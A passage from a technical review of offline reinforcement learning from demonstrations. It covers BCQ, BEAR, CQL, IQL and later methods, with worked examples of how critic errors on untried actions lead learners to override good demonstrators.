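The training target uses the same procedure in the next state:

y = r + γ max_i [λ min(Q̂₁′, Q̂₂′) + (1 − λ) max(Q̂₁′, Q̂₂′)],

where both critics rate candidate a_i in state s′, and λ is 0.75. If they rate a candidate at −26 and −30, the bracket equals −29. This is less severe than clipped double Q-learning, which would use −30, but it still penalises disagreement between the critics.

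The number of candidates and the size of Φ control how freely the learner can override its demonstrator. BCQ is a form of behaviour cloning when it has one candidate and no perturbation, and it approaches Q-learning when it has unlimited candidates and perturbations that span the whole range of actions. Ten candidates still leave some maximization bias, because BCQ takes the highest of ten ratings, but the critics have relevant data for those ten actions.

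### BCQ's results

Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN and two forms of behaviour cloning on three simulated robots. In all tasks, BCQ did at least as well as the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. It outperformed the other methods in every task except imitation, where plain cloning did best. This exception makes sense because when nearly every demonstrated action is good, a learner gains little from comparing actions and can still choose wrongly.

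BCQ's advantage was clearest with imperfect demonstrations. An expert collected 100,000 transitions, but it acted at random 30% of the time, and its other actions had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Cloning and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly, while BCQ performed far better than the noisy demonstrator.

Cloning with a squared penalty has difficulty here because it learns the average action. If the expert's intended action is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 30% of the recorded actions are uniformly random, the average is about 0.56, which is neither the expert's action nor another sensible one. A critic can do better because the data also include the consequences of the random actions. These actions serve as the bad examples that, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, good demonstrations lack.

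In one of two further tests on expert data, Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ and left the rest of BCQ unchanged. As the policy became freer to move away from the generated actions, its performance dropped and its value estimates became less stable. This is the study's most direct evidence that departing from the data causes the failure. However, a larger Φ also gives the learner more actions to search, so the test doesn't separate the effect of missing data from the effect of selection.

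In the other test, they replaced the generative model with groups of 4 or 10 critics and trained the policy to choose actions to which the critics gave similar values. This stabilised the values but didn't keep the policy to the expert's actions. The larger group estimated uncertainty better, which fits An and colleagues' later finding that Hopper could require hundreds of critics.

A learner does not need expert data if its data covers the possible actions well. Fujimoto and colleagues trained BCQ and DDPG on 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour in two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Both algorithms learned both tasks, although DDPG had failed when trained on a million expert transitions from Hopper.

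With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on the HalfCheetah running robot after 750,000 or more updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike the data. Liu and colleagues later trained BCQ on a Hopper dataset with the same kind of imperfect demonstrations. It at first outperformed both cloning and DDPG, but lost its gains as training continued. The collapse disappeared when they also ignored the future value of the rarest 2% of states. BCQ limits which actions the learner considers in a state, but it can still rely on values from states that the data barely covers.

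Keeping the policy close to the data is still one of the main approaches to this problem. *SMAC* (2026) lists it with two others: keeping the policy's own actions out of the training target, and lowering the values of actions outside the data. Kim and Lee's method, which is derived directly from BCQ, trains the generative model on unsupported actions as well as recorded ones, so that the model learns which directions lead away from the data.

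A learner needs such a constraint less when its data is more varied. Agarwal and colleagues trained standard algorithms on every transition from a DQN agent's training, 50 million per Atari game, which ranged from its early mistakes to its best play. Without any constraint, QR-DQN beat the fully trained agent in 45 of 60 games. These scores use the best result during training, which an offline learner couldn't identify without trying out its policies. With a random 1% of the data, the algorithms performed far worse.

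*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) used a narrower dataset, closer to a set of demonstrations. A single partly trained agent played nine Atari games for 10 million transitions each, with 20% random actions in most episodes. Standard algorithms, including QR-DQN, generally did worse than this noisy player. A version of BCQ that excluded actions the player was unlikely to take did best in every game. In most games, though, it only matched the same player's performance without the random actions. The paper describes this result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true reinforcement learning.

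## How errors spread and why expert data is the hard case: the BEAR study, 2019

The guarantees in the BCQ study assume a table of values that matches its training targets exactly, which no neural network does. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. They studied how errors spread through an approximate critic and how much freedom a learner can have before those errors ruin its policy. They defined *bootstrapping error* as the error that enters when a target uses the value of an action outside the data. Their algorithm, BEAR (Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction), is designed to keep that error from building up.

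### Inherited error and new error

Q-learning proceeds in rounds. In round k, the learner computes targets from the previous critic, Q_(k−1), and fits a new critic, Q_k, to them. Kumar and colleagues follow two quantities. The total error ζ_k(s,a) is the distance between Q_k and the true value of the action if the best possible policy takes over afterwards. The new error δ_k(s,a) is the distance between Q_k and its target. If every action has a fixed outcome, then

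ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max ζ_(k−1)(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions in the next state. The total error is at most the mistake made in this round's fitting plus the discounted error at the next action.

Training reduces δ only where there is data. An untried grip has a correct target, computed from the reward and next state the grip would produce, but the learner has never seen either. Training never compares the critic's rating of that grip with its target, so the rating's new error can stay large in every round.

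Suppose the critic in the lifting task fits every recorded grip to within 0.1 of its target, but overrates one untried grip by 20 points. For the recorded action that leads to that state, the error bound is 0.1 + 0.98 × 20 = 19.7. Twenty steps before the untried grip, the bound is still about 15. The actual error is usually smaller than the bound. If the best grip in that state is truly worth −28 and the untried one −33, the critic rates the untried grip at −13, so it overrates the state by 15 points. Fitting the targets more closely would not help, because the targets contain the error.

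Kumar and colleagues illustrated this with a small gridworld. The learner must go from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the data comes from a policy that heads for the bottom-right and occasionally takes a random step. They mapped the errors under three rules about which actions the targets could use. When the targets could use any action, large errors started where the data was thin and spread into the well-covered cells. When the targets could use only the data policy's own choices, much less error spread, but the learner learned the values of walking to the wrong corner. When the targets could use any action that the data policy took with reasonable probability, most of the error stayed in the thinly covered region, and the quality of the solution dropped only slightly.

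### Expert recordings and random ones

The study's main evidence that expert data is difficult comes from the HalfCheetah running robot. Kumar and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic offline on several sizes of dataset recorded from an expert. The learned policies earned negative returns, while a robot that never moved would score about zero. The critics' values were so large and positive that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale.

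The returns fell as training went on, and more data did not fix the problem, as it usually does for *overfitting*, where a network memorises a small dataset and performs badly elsewhere. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, compares runs with 10,000 and 100,000 transitions. In some runs the values grew without limit, and in another they settled at the wrong level. More recordings of the same expert mostly repeat the same actions, so they add little information about other actions. DDPG had failed in the same way on a million expert transitions in the BCQ study.

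Ordinary offline learning with TD3 often did well when Kumar and colleagues trained it on a million transitions from a policy that chose its actions uniformly at random. Such a policy can take any action, so no action is outside the data in the states it visits. TD3 failed on near-optimal data because, according to Kumar and colleagues, such data "does not illustrate mistakes". Gao and colleagues had made a similar argument about good demonstrations, and the difference between the two results supports it.

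The comparison isn't clean, however, because random and expert policies also visit different states, and beating a random policy is much easier than matching an expert. Ostrovski and colleagues ran a more controlled test with their pairs of Atari agents, in which a passive learner trains on the data that an active one collects. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive learner's score came substantially closer to the active agent's. They then added randomness to the game instead, so that it sometimes repeated the previous action rather than carrying out the chosen one. This made no substantial difference to the passive learner.

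### Two ways to lose value

A learner can avoid untried actions by copying its demonstrator exactly, but then it can't improve. Kumar and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner may consider when it computes its targets. In the long run, the expected gap between the value of the learned policy and that of the best policy is at most

[γ/(1−γ)²] · C(Π) · E[max δ] + α(Π)/(1−γ).

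Here δ(s,a) is the largest new error at any round. The maximum runs over the policies in Π, and E averages over the states in the data. (In the appendix, the proof gives the first term an additional factor of 2.)

C(Π), the *concentrability coefficient*, measures how far the policies in Π can stray from the data. It is 1 if a single policy collected the data and Π contains only that policy. It grows as Π admits policies that often visit states rare in the data, and it can be infinite if they reach states the data lacks. The other constant, α(Π), measures the loss from too tight a constraint. It is the largest amount by which restricting the next choice to Π lowers a target computed from the true optimal values. Adding policies to Π never lowers C or raises α.

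The bound is too loose to predict how well a learner will do. With γ = 0.98, the first factor is 2,450, so an average new error of 0.1 gives a bound of 245 even when C is 1, while all values in the lifting task lie within a range of 50. The bound is more useful for showing how the two losses trade off. A constraint is worthwhile if it reduces the loss from error by more than it adds by ruling out good actions.

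Kumar and colleagues then choose a particular Π. It contains every policy that avoids actions that the data-collecting policy β takes with probability below a threshold ε. For this set,

C(Π) ≤ C(β) · [1 + γ(1−ε)/((1−γ)f)],

where f is the smallest share of the data that falls in any state these policies can reach. A higher ε excludes more actions and so protects the learner better, but it may also exclude the best action. The bound becomes very large if a reachable state is rare in the data, which is the weakness that Liu and colleagues later exposed in BCQ.

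### Matching the support or the distribution

The threshold determines which actions are allowed, but not how often the learner may take them. Kumar and colleagues call this matching the *support* of the data. Matching its *distribution* would also require the learner to take each action about as often as the demonstrator did. If the data comes from a uniformly random policy, a learner that matches only the support can settle on the best action in each state, while one that matches the distribution must keep acting randomly.

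In Kumar's example, a learner can move left or right along a line to reach a goal. Between the start and the goal, the policy that collected the data moves the wrong way 90% of the time. A strong penalty for departing from the policy's distribution makes the learner copy these wrong moves, and its chance of reaching the goal approaches zero as the line gets longer. A weak penalty lets the learner choose the correct moves, but on the far side of the start it also lets untried actions into the targets, and their errors can draw the learner away from the goal. No single penalty strength suits every state, but a support constraint solves the problem because both moves are in the data wherever the learner needs to choose between them.

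In this argument, Kumar and colleagues assume that the critic is about as accurate for rare recorded actions as for common ones, which they justify by the flexibility of neural networks. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had argued in the BCQ paper that a critic instead fits the most common actions best. Kumar and colleagues also tried giving rare actions more weight in the critic's training, but this helped little.

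If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the two constraints are nearly the same, and both reduce to imitation.

### How BEAR works

BEAR can't compute the support exactly, because it doesn't know the probabilities with which the demonstrator chose each action. It compares samples instead, using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For actions x from the actor and y from the data,

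MMD² = mean k(x,x′) − 2 · mean k(x,y) + mean k(y,y′),

where the *kernel* k(x,y) is close to 1 for similar actions and close to 0 for very different ones. The result is small when the actor's actions resemble the recorded ones about as much as each group resembles itself.

With many samples, MMD would match the whole distribution, so BEAR uses only four or five. In simulations with bell-shaped data, Kumar and colleagues found that with so few samples, MMD couldn't reliably distinguish the data from a uniform spread over the same range. It therefore mostly penalises actions outside that range.

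Each training step runs as follows:

1. The learner draws a batch of recorded transitions.
2. For each next state, a slowly updated copy of the actor proposes several actions. Several critics rate each proposal, and the learner combines their lowest and highest ratings in a weighted average, as BCQ does. The proposal with the highest combined rating supplies the target.
3. All the critics train on that target.
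4. A separate model, fitted to the recorded actions, supplies the data samples for MMD, and the actor supplies its own.
5. The actor changes its weights to raise the lowest of the critics' ratings, while trying to keep the average MMD below 0.05. A penalty weight rises when MMD is above this limit and falls when it is below.
6. The target networks move slightly towards the current ones.

When BEAR acts, it samples several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest rating, so some maximization bias remains, as in BCQ.

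### Results on three kinds of data

Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on four simulated robots, with a million transitions per dataset and five runs per method. The medium-quality data came from a partly trained policy and represented imperfect demonstrations. For the offline version of DQfD, they used an actor-critic learner with an added loss that raised the values of recorded actions.

| Data | TD3 | BCQ | Cloning | Offline DQfD | BEAR |
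|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Often did well | Poor | Poor | Could be unstable | Beat the data's average return |
| Medium | Far below BEAR | Often level with cloning | Competitive on some robots | Often diverged | Best overall |
| Near-optimal | Failed | Close to cloning | Good | Could be unstable | Matched the expert |

BEAR was the only method that learned from both random and near-optimal data, although TD3 did best on random data. BEAR also beat the other methods on a simulated humanoid, with medium and random data. Its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

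Kumar and colleagues attribute DQfD's divergence to accumulated error from actions outside the data, which its loss did not lower. This matters for learning from demonstrations because the loss raises the ratings of recorded actions, which might seem an obvious way to stop a critic from preferring other actions.

In a published review, one of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers was less impressed, noting that cloning was very competitive on medium data from HalfCheetah and Ant and that BEAR's performance degenerated on Hopper. The reviewer also argued that BEAR had no clear advantage on random or optimal data, since a simpler method did well on each. Even so, BEAR has an advantage on those datasets because the user doesn't need to know which kind of data they have.

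### Did the support constraint make the difference?

When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, results on medium data got worse even after extensive tuning. They took this as evidence for matching the support. Wu, Tucker and Nachum reached a different conclusion on the same four robots in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

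Wu and colleagues collected five datasets per robot from partly trained policies, with different kinds and amounts of noise. When they tuned the learning rate and constraint strength separately for each method, MMD, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance did about equally well. KL divergence looked worse when they reused the settings that suited MMD, so poor tuning can give MMD a false advantage. They also briefly tried measures designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit.

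They also found that BEAR did not work as described. At the recommended limit of 0.05, the penalty weight rose throughout training, which implies that the actor almost never satisfied the constraint. In effect, BEAR was applying a large penalty for departing from the data, and a fixed penalty did slightly better.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the distinction between support and distribution had little effect because noise in these datasets varied the states more than the actions taken in any one state. They expect the distinction to matter more in smaller problems, where the same state recurs. Recorded demonstrations of a robot arm probably resemble their datasets in this respect, since the arm rarely returns to exactly the same position.

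MMD can fail when the data comes from two different policies. *BRAC+* (2021) tested datasets that combine a partly trained policy with an expert. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the learner that used MMD did no better than cloning, while the one that used KL divergence did much better. According to the paper, this happens because the recorded actions form separate clusters and MMD gives only a low penalty to actions outside them. If half of the demonstrators grip the block from the left and half from the right, a grip through the middle might get a low penalty even though nobody used it.

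These results cast doubt on BEAR's particular constraint, but not on the case for having one. On the datasets of Wu and colleagues, unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic worked on HalfCheetah but failed on the other three robots.

### The Atari dispute over coverage

The two Atari studies in the previous section reached opposite conclusions about some of the same standard algorithms. On a scale where the fully trained DQN agent scores 100%, Agarwal and colleagues measured a median of 83% for offline DQN and 119% for QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average. Their own method, Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), which trains on randomly weighted averages of several value estimates, reached 124%. All three did poorly when Fujimoto and colleagues trained them on a single player's data.

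| | Agarwal and colleagues | Fujimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | All policies from one agent's training, from beginner to best | One partly trained agent, held fixed |
| Transitions per game | 50 million | 10 million |
| Random actions | Frequent early in training, then rare | 20% in four-fifths of episodes, 0.1% in the rest |
| Games | 60 | 9 |
| QR-DQN offline | Beat the fully trained agent in most games | Generally below the noisy player |

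The first dataset is five times as large, so its size could explain part of the difference. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained QR-DQN and REM on only the first 20 million frames of each game. That is about 5 million transitions, half as many as Fujimoto and colleagues used, but they came from many different policies. In most of the games tested, both algorithms still beat the best policy that had contributed data.

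The fixed player had learned from 10 million steps of its own practice. The offline learners trained on 10 million of its recorded steps, with four times as many updates, but the standard ones still did worse than the fixed player. In many games their value estimates diverged, and drops in score coincided with the divergence.

About 16% of the fixed player's actions were random. Some Atari games have 18 possible actions, so in those games each alternative to the player's usual choice would appear in only about 1% of its visits to a typical state.

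Ostrovski and colleagues later tested the effect of variety more directly. They stopped an agent partway through training, then trained a copy of it on either a continuing stream of data from the frozen policy or the fixed contents of the agent's replay buffer, which held experience from many earlier versions of the policy. The copy's performance collapsed in both cases, but more slowly with the replay buffer. When they gave a passive learner a larger buffer from the start, its performance mostly declined more slowly but still fell well behind the active agent's. Variety helps, but a learner may need a very large amount of it.

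Most sets of demonstrations resemble the single player's data more than a full training history, and they are usually much narrower. A hundred recordings of a skilled person contain far fewer than 10 million transitions and few deliberate mistakes. So the success of standard algorithms on Agarwal and colleagues' data is little reason to trust an unconstrained critic trained only on demonstrations. Adding recordings of a learner's earlier failures to the demonstrations could make its critic more reliable, even though it would make a cloned policy worse.

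### When values grow without limit

The recursion shows how error can spread, but it doesn't show when a critic's values will grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, traced this growth to how a network generalises. Let x be a recorded state and action, and x* the next state together with the action the learner would take there. Training on x also changes the rating of x*, because both ratings depend on the same weights. If k(x*,x) measures the strength of that link, a small training step of size η multiplies the gap between the rating of x and its target by

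1 + η[γk(x*,x) − k(x,x)].

The gap shrinks if the bracket is negative and grows if it is positive. Suppose a step raises the rating of a demonstrated action by 1 and that of x* by 1.2. With γ = 0.98, the target rises by about 1.18, so the gap grows. The next step starts with a larger gap and widens it again. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*. With γ = 0.8, the target would rise by only 0.96, and the gap would shrink.

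For a whole dataset, the bracket becomes a matrix, and the values diverge if its largest eigenvalue has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues monitored this eigenvalue during training, and it turned positive in the runs that diverged. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at step 605, and the network crashed at that step.

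In a standard network, training on one input can change the output most at inputs far from the data. In one two-dimensional example, a change at a point near the origin produced a change about 4.5 times as large at a distant point. Accordingly, the learner's preferred actions drifted to the edge of the allowed range whenever its values diverged. For a robot arm, actions at the edge would be the largest possible movements, which a careful demonstrator rarely makes. Training on the demonstrator's actions could then raise the values of these extreme movements faster than the values of the actions it was meant to reinforce.

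Yue and colleagues' remedy is layer normalisation, which weakens the link to distant inputs. They tested it on randomly chosen transitions from nine standard robot datasets. With 1% of the transitions, every method they tried diverged without it, including those that constrain the policy or lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Total scores were between about 50 and 150, compared with 900 for matching an expert on all nine. Layer normalisation raised the score of Conservative Q-Learning from 50 to 300, and that of TD3 with an added cloning loss from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full datasets.

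Selecting transitions at random also breaks up the recordings. In a complete recording, the next state appears again at the start of the following transition, with its own recorded action, so the critic trains on at least one value there. If the following transition is missing, the target depends entirely on extrapolation. Transitions from a few complete demonstrations may therefore be safer than the same number scattered across many.

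The theory leaves out target networks and policy constraints, and assumes that the learner's preferred actions eventually stop changing. Yue and colleagues saw these actions stop changing in their experiments but couldn't explain why. The analysis also doesn't extend to live training, where new data keeps changing the links between inputs.

Stable values can still rank actions wrongly. Wu and colleagues compared learned values with actual performance across many settings and random seeds, and found that the values poorly predicted which policy was better, even when they stayed within a reasonable range.

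## Why wrongful overrides fall on untried actions: the argument and its tests since 2020

A critic whose values stay within a sensible range can still rate the wrong action highest. On a fixed dataset, that action will usually be an untried one, because the data corrects the critic's errors only on recorded actions. The learner then picks actions that the critic happens to overrate.

### How the errors build up

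If the critic overrates a grip that the arm has used many times, each recording of that grip supplies a target, and training on those targets brings the rating down. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error that comes from having too few recordings. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so four times as many recordings halve it. For a grip with no recordings, the formula would divide by zero, so they substitute a number at least as large as the whole range of possible returns, which means the data rules out no possible value.

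The network still rates the untried grip, but *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that the rating can depend on extrapolation. Extrapolation may work well for a grip a millimetre from a recorded one but badly for a grip on the other side of the block.

These errors can be overestimates or underestimates, but the learner acts only on the overestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is strongest for the actions whose errors vary most.

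An actor's training leads it to overrated grips, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. A demonstration fixes the critic's rating of the demonstrated grip, but not the slope of the ratings around it. Unless that slope is exactly zero, some nearby grip has a higher rating, and the actor moves towards it even if it started as a perfect copy of the demonstrator. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a self-reinforcing loop in which the actor shifts towards overrated actions outside the data, where the critic is even less reliable.

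The demonstrator's skill makes this worse because, as Gao and colleagues observed, good demonstrations leave out bad actions. A person who knows that a hard squeeze will shoot the block out of the gripper never squeezes hard, and nothing in the data distinguishes a grip they avoided from one they never thought of. Behaviour cloning partly uses this omission, since a policy that copies the recorded actions doesn't take the others, but ordinary critic training doesn't use it at all.

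### Five tried and five untried alternatives

Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 10 and every alternative is worth 9. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on tried actions (including the demonstrated one) and 2 on untried ones.

An alternative outranks the demonstrated action if its error exceeds the demonstrated action's by more than 1. For a tried alternative, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the chance of outranking the demonstrated action is about 0.08. For an untried alternative, the standard deviation is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, and the chance is about 0.31.

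Now let the learner choose the highest-rated action when there are five alternatives of each kind.

| Highest-rated action | Chance |
|---|---|
| The demonstrated action | 16% |
| One of the five tried alternatives | 3% |
| One of the five untried alternatives | 81% |

About 96% of the wrongful overrides fall on untried actions, although these make up half of the alternatives and are no worse than the rest. The highest of the five untried ratings averages 11.3, which is above the true value of the best action. If the learner could choose only from the five tried alternatives, it would wrongly override the demonstrator 24% of the time.

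A larger advantage for the demonstrator gives only limited protection against untried actions. If every alternative were worth only 7, a tried one would almost never win, but an untried one would still win 31% of the time. A real critic's errors are correlated between similar actions, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how often a real learner would wrongly override its demonstrator.

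### How little a high rating proves

A learner could correct much of this by shrinking the ratings towards a prior, as Smith and Winkler proposed, if the noise in each rating were known. Suppose the prior for action values in this state has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight on each rating is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances, which is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for a tried action and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for an untried one.

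If the critic rates a tried action at 12, the adjusted estimate is 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 11.4. If it rates an untried action at 12, the adjusted estimate is only 9.6, which is less than the 9.8 for a demonstrated action rated 10. The untried action would need a rating above 13 to overtake the demonstrated one. Its rating of 12 also reduces the uncertainty only slightly, lowering the standard deviation from 1 to 0.89.

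Shrinkage changes the order of these ratings because some are noisier than others. Shrinking the ratings of all eleven actions cuts wrongful overrides from 84% to 34%, and those that remain fall equally on tried and untried alternatives.

An ordinary critic outputs a rating with no estimate of its noise, so the learner can't make this correction directly. Several methods since 2020 use a cruder rule that disfavors untried actions, and their results test the argument. Changing how the learner treats those actions and seeing whether the failure goes away is more informative than finding that overrides land on them. That finding would be weak evidence because, with a narrow dataset, nearly every alternative is untried.

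### Marking untried actions down

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, lowers the ratings of actions that the critic favours and raises those of recorded actions. For each state it adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

α [log Σ_a exp(Q̂(s,a)) − average Q̂(s,a) over the recorded actions].

The first term in the brackets is a smoothed version of the highest rating, like the one Gao and colleagues used. If an untried action has the highest rating, the penalty lowers that rating. If the recorded actions already have the highest ratings, the two terms nearly cancel. The number α sets the penalty's strength.

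With a table of values, a general form of the update is

new rating = target − α [μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1],

where β is the policy that collected the data and μ is a policy that prefers highly rated actions. Suppose the demonstrator took one grip 90% of the time and another 10%, and the critic rates them equally, so that μ gives each a probability of one half. The update lowers the rare grip by 4α and raises the common one by 0.44α. An action absent from the data would again mean dividing by zero, and the proofs assume that every action has some probability in the data. The theory therefore covers rare actions better than missing ones.

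Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α makes the average gap between the ratings of the data's actions and those of μ's actions wider than the true gap. The difference in error described in the first section now favours the demonstrator on average, though not necessarily for every action.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on the Hopper robot by drawing several random actions in each recorded state and subtracting the critic's rating of the recorded action from its highest rating of a random one. Under BEAR, the 2019 method that keeps the actor near the data, the difference was positive on expert data throughout training and kept growing. It was smaller but still positive on data from a mediocre policy. Under CQL it was generally negative. BEAR's critic therefore still rated random actions above an expert's, even though the actor was constrained, and the policy eventually deteriorated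 as well. Kumar and colleagues didn't run the random actions to see how well they performed, but it is unlikely that they were typically better than the expert's.

Taking the lower of two critics' ratings also doesn't replace the penalty. On a mixture of mediocre and expert Hopper data, this method overestimated the policy's value by 3.7 million, and taking the lowest of twenty ratings still overestimated it by about 24,000. BEAR overestimated it by 66, and CQL underestimated it by 43.

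The scores fit the argument closely. CQL's version for robots adds the penalty to Soft Actor-Critic, and the table compares CQL with plain Soft Actor-Critic on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Random data, without penalty | Random data, CQL | Expert data, without penalty | Expert data, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.5 | 35.4 | −1.9 | 104.8 |
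| Hopper | 11.3 | 10.8 | 0.7 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d | 4.1 | 7.0 | −0.3 | 153.9 |

The penalty made little difference on random data, which covers the possible actions, but it took the learner from complete failure to expert performance on expert data, which doesn't cover them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Kumar and colleagues took the no-penalty scores from an earlier benchmark paper and used a lower learning rate for CQL's actor. Simple cloning also scored between 107 and 126 on the expert data, so on two of the three robots the penalty mainly stopped the learner from overriding a good demonstrator.

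The same pattern appears in Atari games as the data grows. With 1% of a DQN agent's recorded experience, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert and the unpenalised QR-DQN scored 384. With 10%, CQL scored 13,856 and QR-DQN scored 7,091. On Asterix, QR-DQN scored slightly higher than CQL with 10% of the data.

### Never evaluating them

If the trouble starts when the critic evaluates untried actions, a learner that never does so during training should avoid it. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed such a learner, known as IQL. It needs the value of a good action in the next state without searching over all actions, so it trains a separate state value V(s) on recorded actions only, with the loss

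|τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q̂(s,a) − V(s).

At τ = 0.5, V(s) settles at the average rating of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions rated above V(s), which pulls V(s) towards the highest rating among them. If half the recorded actions in a state are rated 10 and half are rated 9, V(s) is 9.5 at τ = 0.5, 9.7 at τ = 0.7 and 9.9 at τ = 0.9. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), which involves no next action.

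IQL needs a separate state value, V(s), because outcomes can be random. If the learner applied the lopsided loss directly to the targets, it would overvalue actions that happened to have lucky outcomes. IQL averages over outcomes when it trains Q̂ and favours high values only when it compares actions. Its policy is trained to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q̂(s,a) − V(s))), where β is here a constant that sets how strongly the policy favours better actions.

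On nine locomotion datasets, IQL scored a total of 692, about the same as CQL's 699 and well above cloning's 467. On six AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must walk through a maze, IQL scored 378 out of about 600, CQL 304 and cloning 100. The data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no good attempts, so the learner must join the useful parts of different attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a learner can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

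Avoiding untried actions isn't enough to produce that improvement. One-step methods also avoid them, by learning what each recorded action is worth if the data-collecting policy acts from then on, and then improving the policy once. They scored 685 on locomotion, about the same as IQL, but only 125 on AntMaze. Kostrikov and colleagues show why, using a small maze with data from one good attempt and 99 random ones. A random walker rarely reaches the goal, so values that assume random walking from then on shrink quickly with distance from the goal, and noise makes the route hard to detect.

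It is less clear that these methods beat imitation on human demonstrations. For the pen-turning task with 25 demonstrations, Kumar and colleagues report scores of 34.4 for cloning and 37.5 and 55.8 for two versions of CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues report 63.9 for cloning and 71.5 for IQL. Both CQL scores are lower than Kostrikov's cloning score.

### How often a random action outranks the recorded one

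IQL's training never uses its critic's ratings of untried actions, so those ratings can be wrong even when IQL performs well. Oh and Lee (2025) checked these ratings in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*. In each recorded state, they drew one action uniformly at random and counted how often the critic rated it above the recorded action. They tested IQL and TD3+BC, which is TD3 with an added cloning loss, each with and without their own remedy.

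The remedy adds noise to each recorded action and trains the critic on the altered action as well. If y is the target for the recorded action a, the target for the altered action a′ is

y − ‖a − a′‖².

So if a recorded grip has a target of 10, a grip 0.5 away from it has a target of 9.75. The noise includes both small and large changes so that it covers the whole range of actions.

| Data | TD3+BC | TD3 with noise | IQL | IQL with noise |
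|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 11.2% | 0.4% | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Hopper, expert | 48.3% | 3.4% | 42.5% | 3.6% |
| Hopper, medium | 37.9% | 3.6% | 36.0% | 4.2% |
| Walker2d, expert | 32.2% | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.1% |
| Walker2d, medium | 31.6% | 0.2% | 14.7% | 0.4% |

On expert Hopper data, TD3+BC's critic did little better than chance at distinguishing an expert's action from a random one. IQL's critic did almost as badly, although its targets never included an untried action. Extrapolation can therefore produce the wrong ranking even when no error is passed back through the targets. IQL's policy is safe because it only reweights recorded actions, but a Q-filter that used the same critic to compare a demonstrated action with an arbitrary one would be unreliable.

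The rates vary widely, and expert data isn't always worse. On HalfCheetah, random actions won more often with medium data than with expert data. Even a 1.4% rate could matter for a learner that searches. If the chance were the same in every state and the draws were independent, the best of ten random actions would win 13% of the time.

Oh and Lee call each of these cases overestimation, but they didn't compare the ratings with true returns, and some random actions may have been better than those a mediocre policy chose. The remedy also trains the critic to rate distant actions lower, so some of the sharp fall in the rates was to be expected. The policies' scores are more independent evidence. Adding the noise raised IQL's average from 72.9 to 79.6 on 18 locomotion datasets and from 58.4 to 68.5 on AntMaze.

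The best amount of noise also depended on the data, consistent with the argument. More noise helped with expert data, which has a narrow range of actions, while less worked better with varied data because too much noise blurred real differences between recorded actions.

### Steering the targets towards safer actions

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change which action the learner evaluates but leave the ratings unchanged. They define a cautious value as the mean of two critics' ratings minus β times half the gap between them, where β sets the degree of caution. They set β to 1, which makes the cautious value the lower of the two ratings, as in TD3.

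In a new step before computing a target, the learner shifts the actor's proposed action a limited distance in the direction in which the cautious value rises fastest. It also uses the shifted action in training the actor. The shift is meant to lead to actions that both critics rate highly and agree about. The limit on this distance shrinks to zero during training.

The table shows results for TD3+BC with and without this change. The value error, measured at 1,000 randomly chosen states, is the difference between the critic's estimate and the discounted return the policy then earned.

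| Task | Value error before | Value error after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 133 | 17 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 341 | 16 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 150 | 16 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| AntMaze, small | 86 | 54 | 78.6 | 95.0 |
| AntMaze, medium | 110 | 79 | 10.6 | 87.4 |
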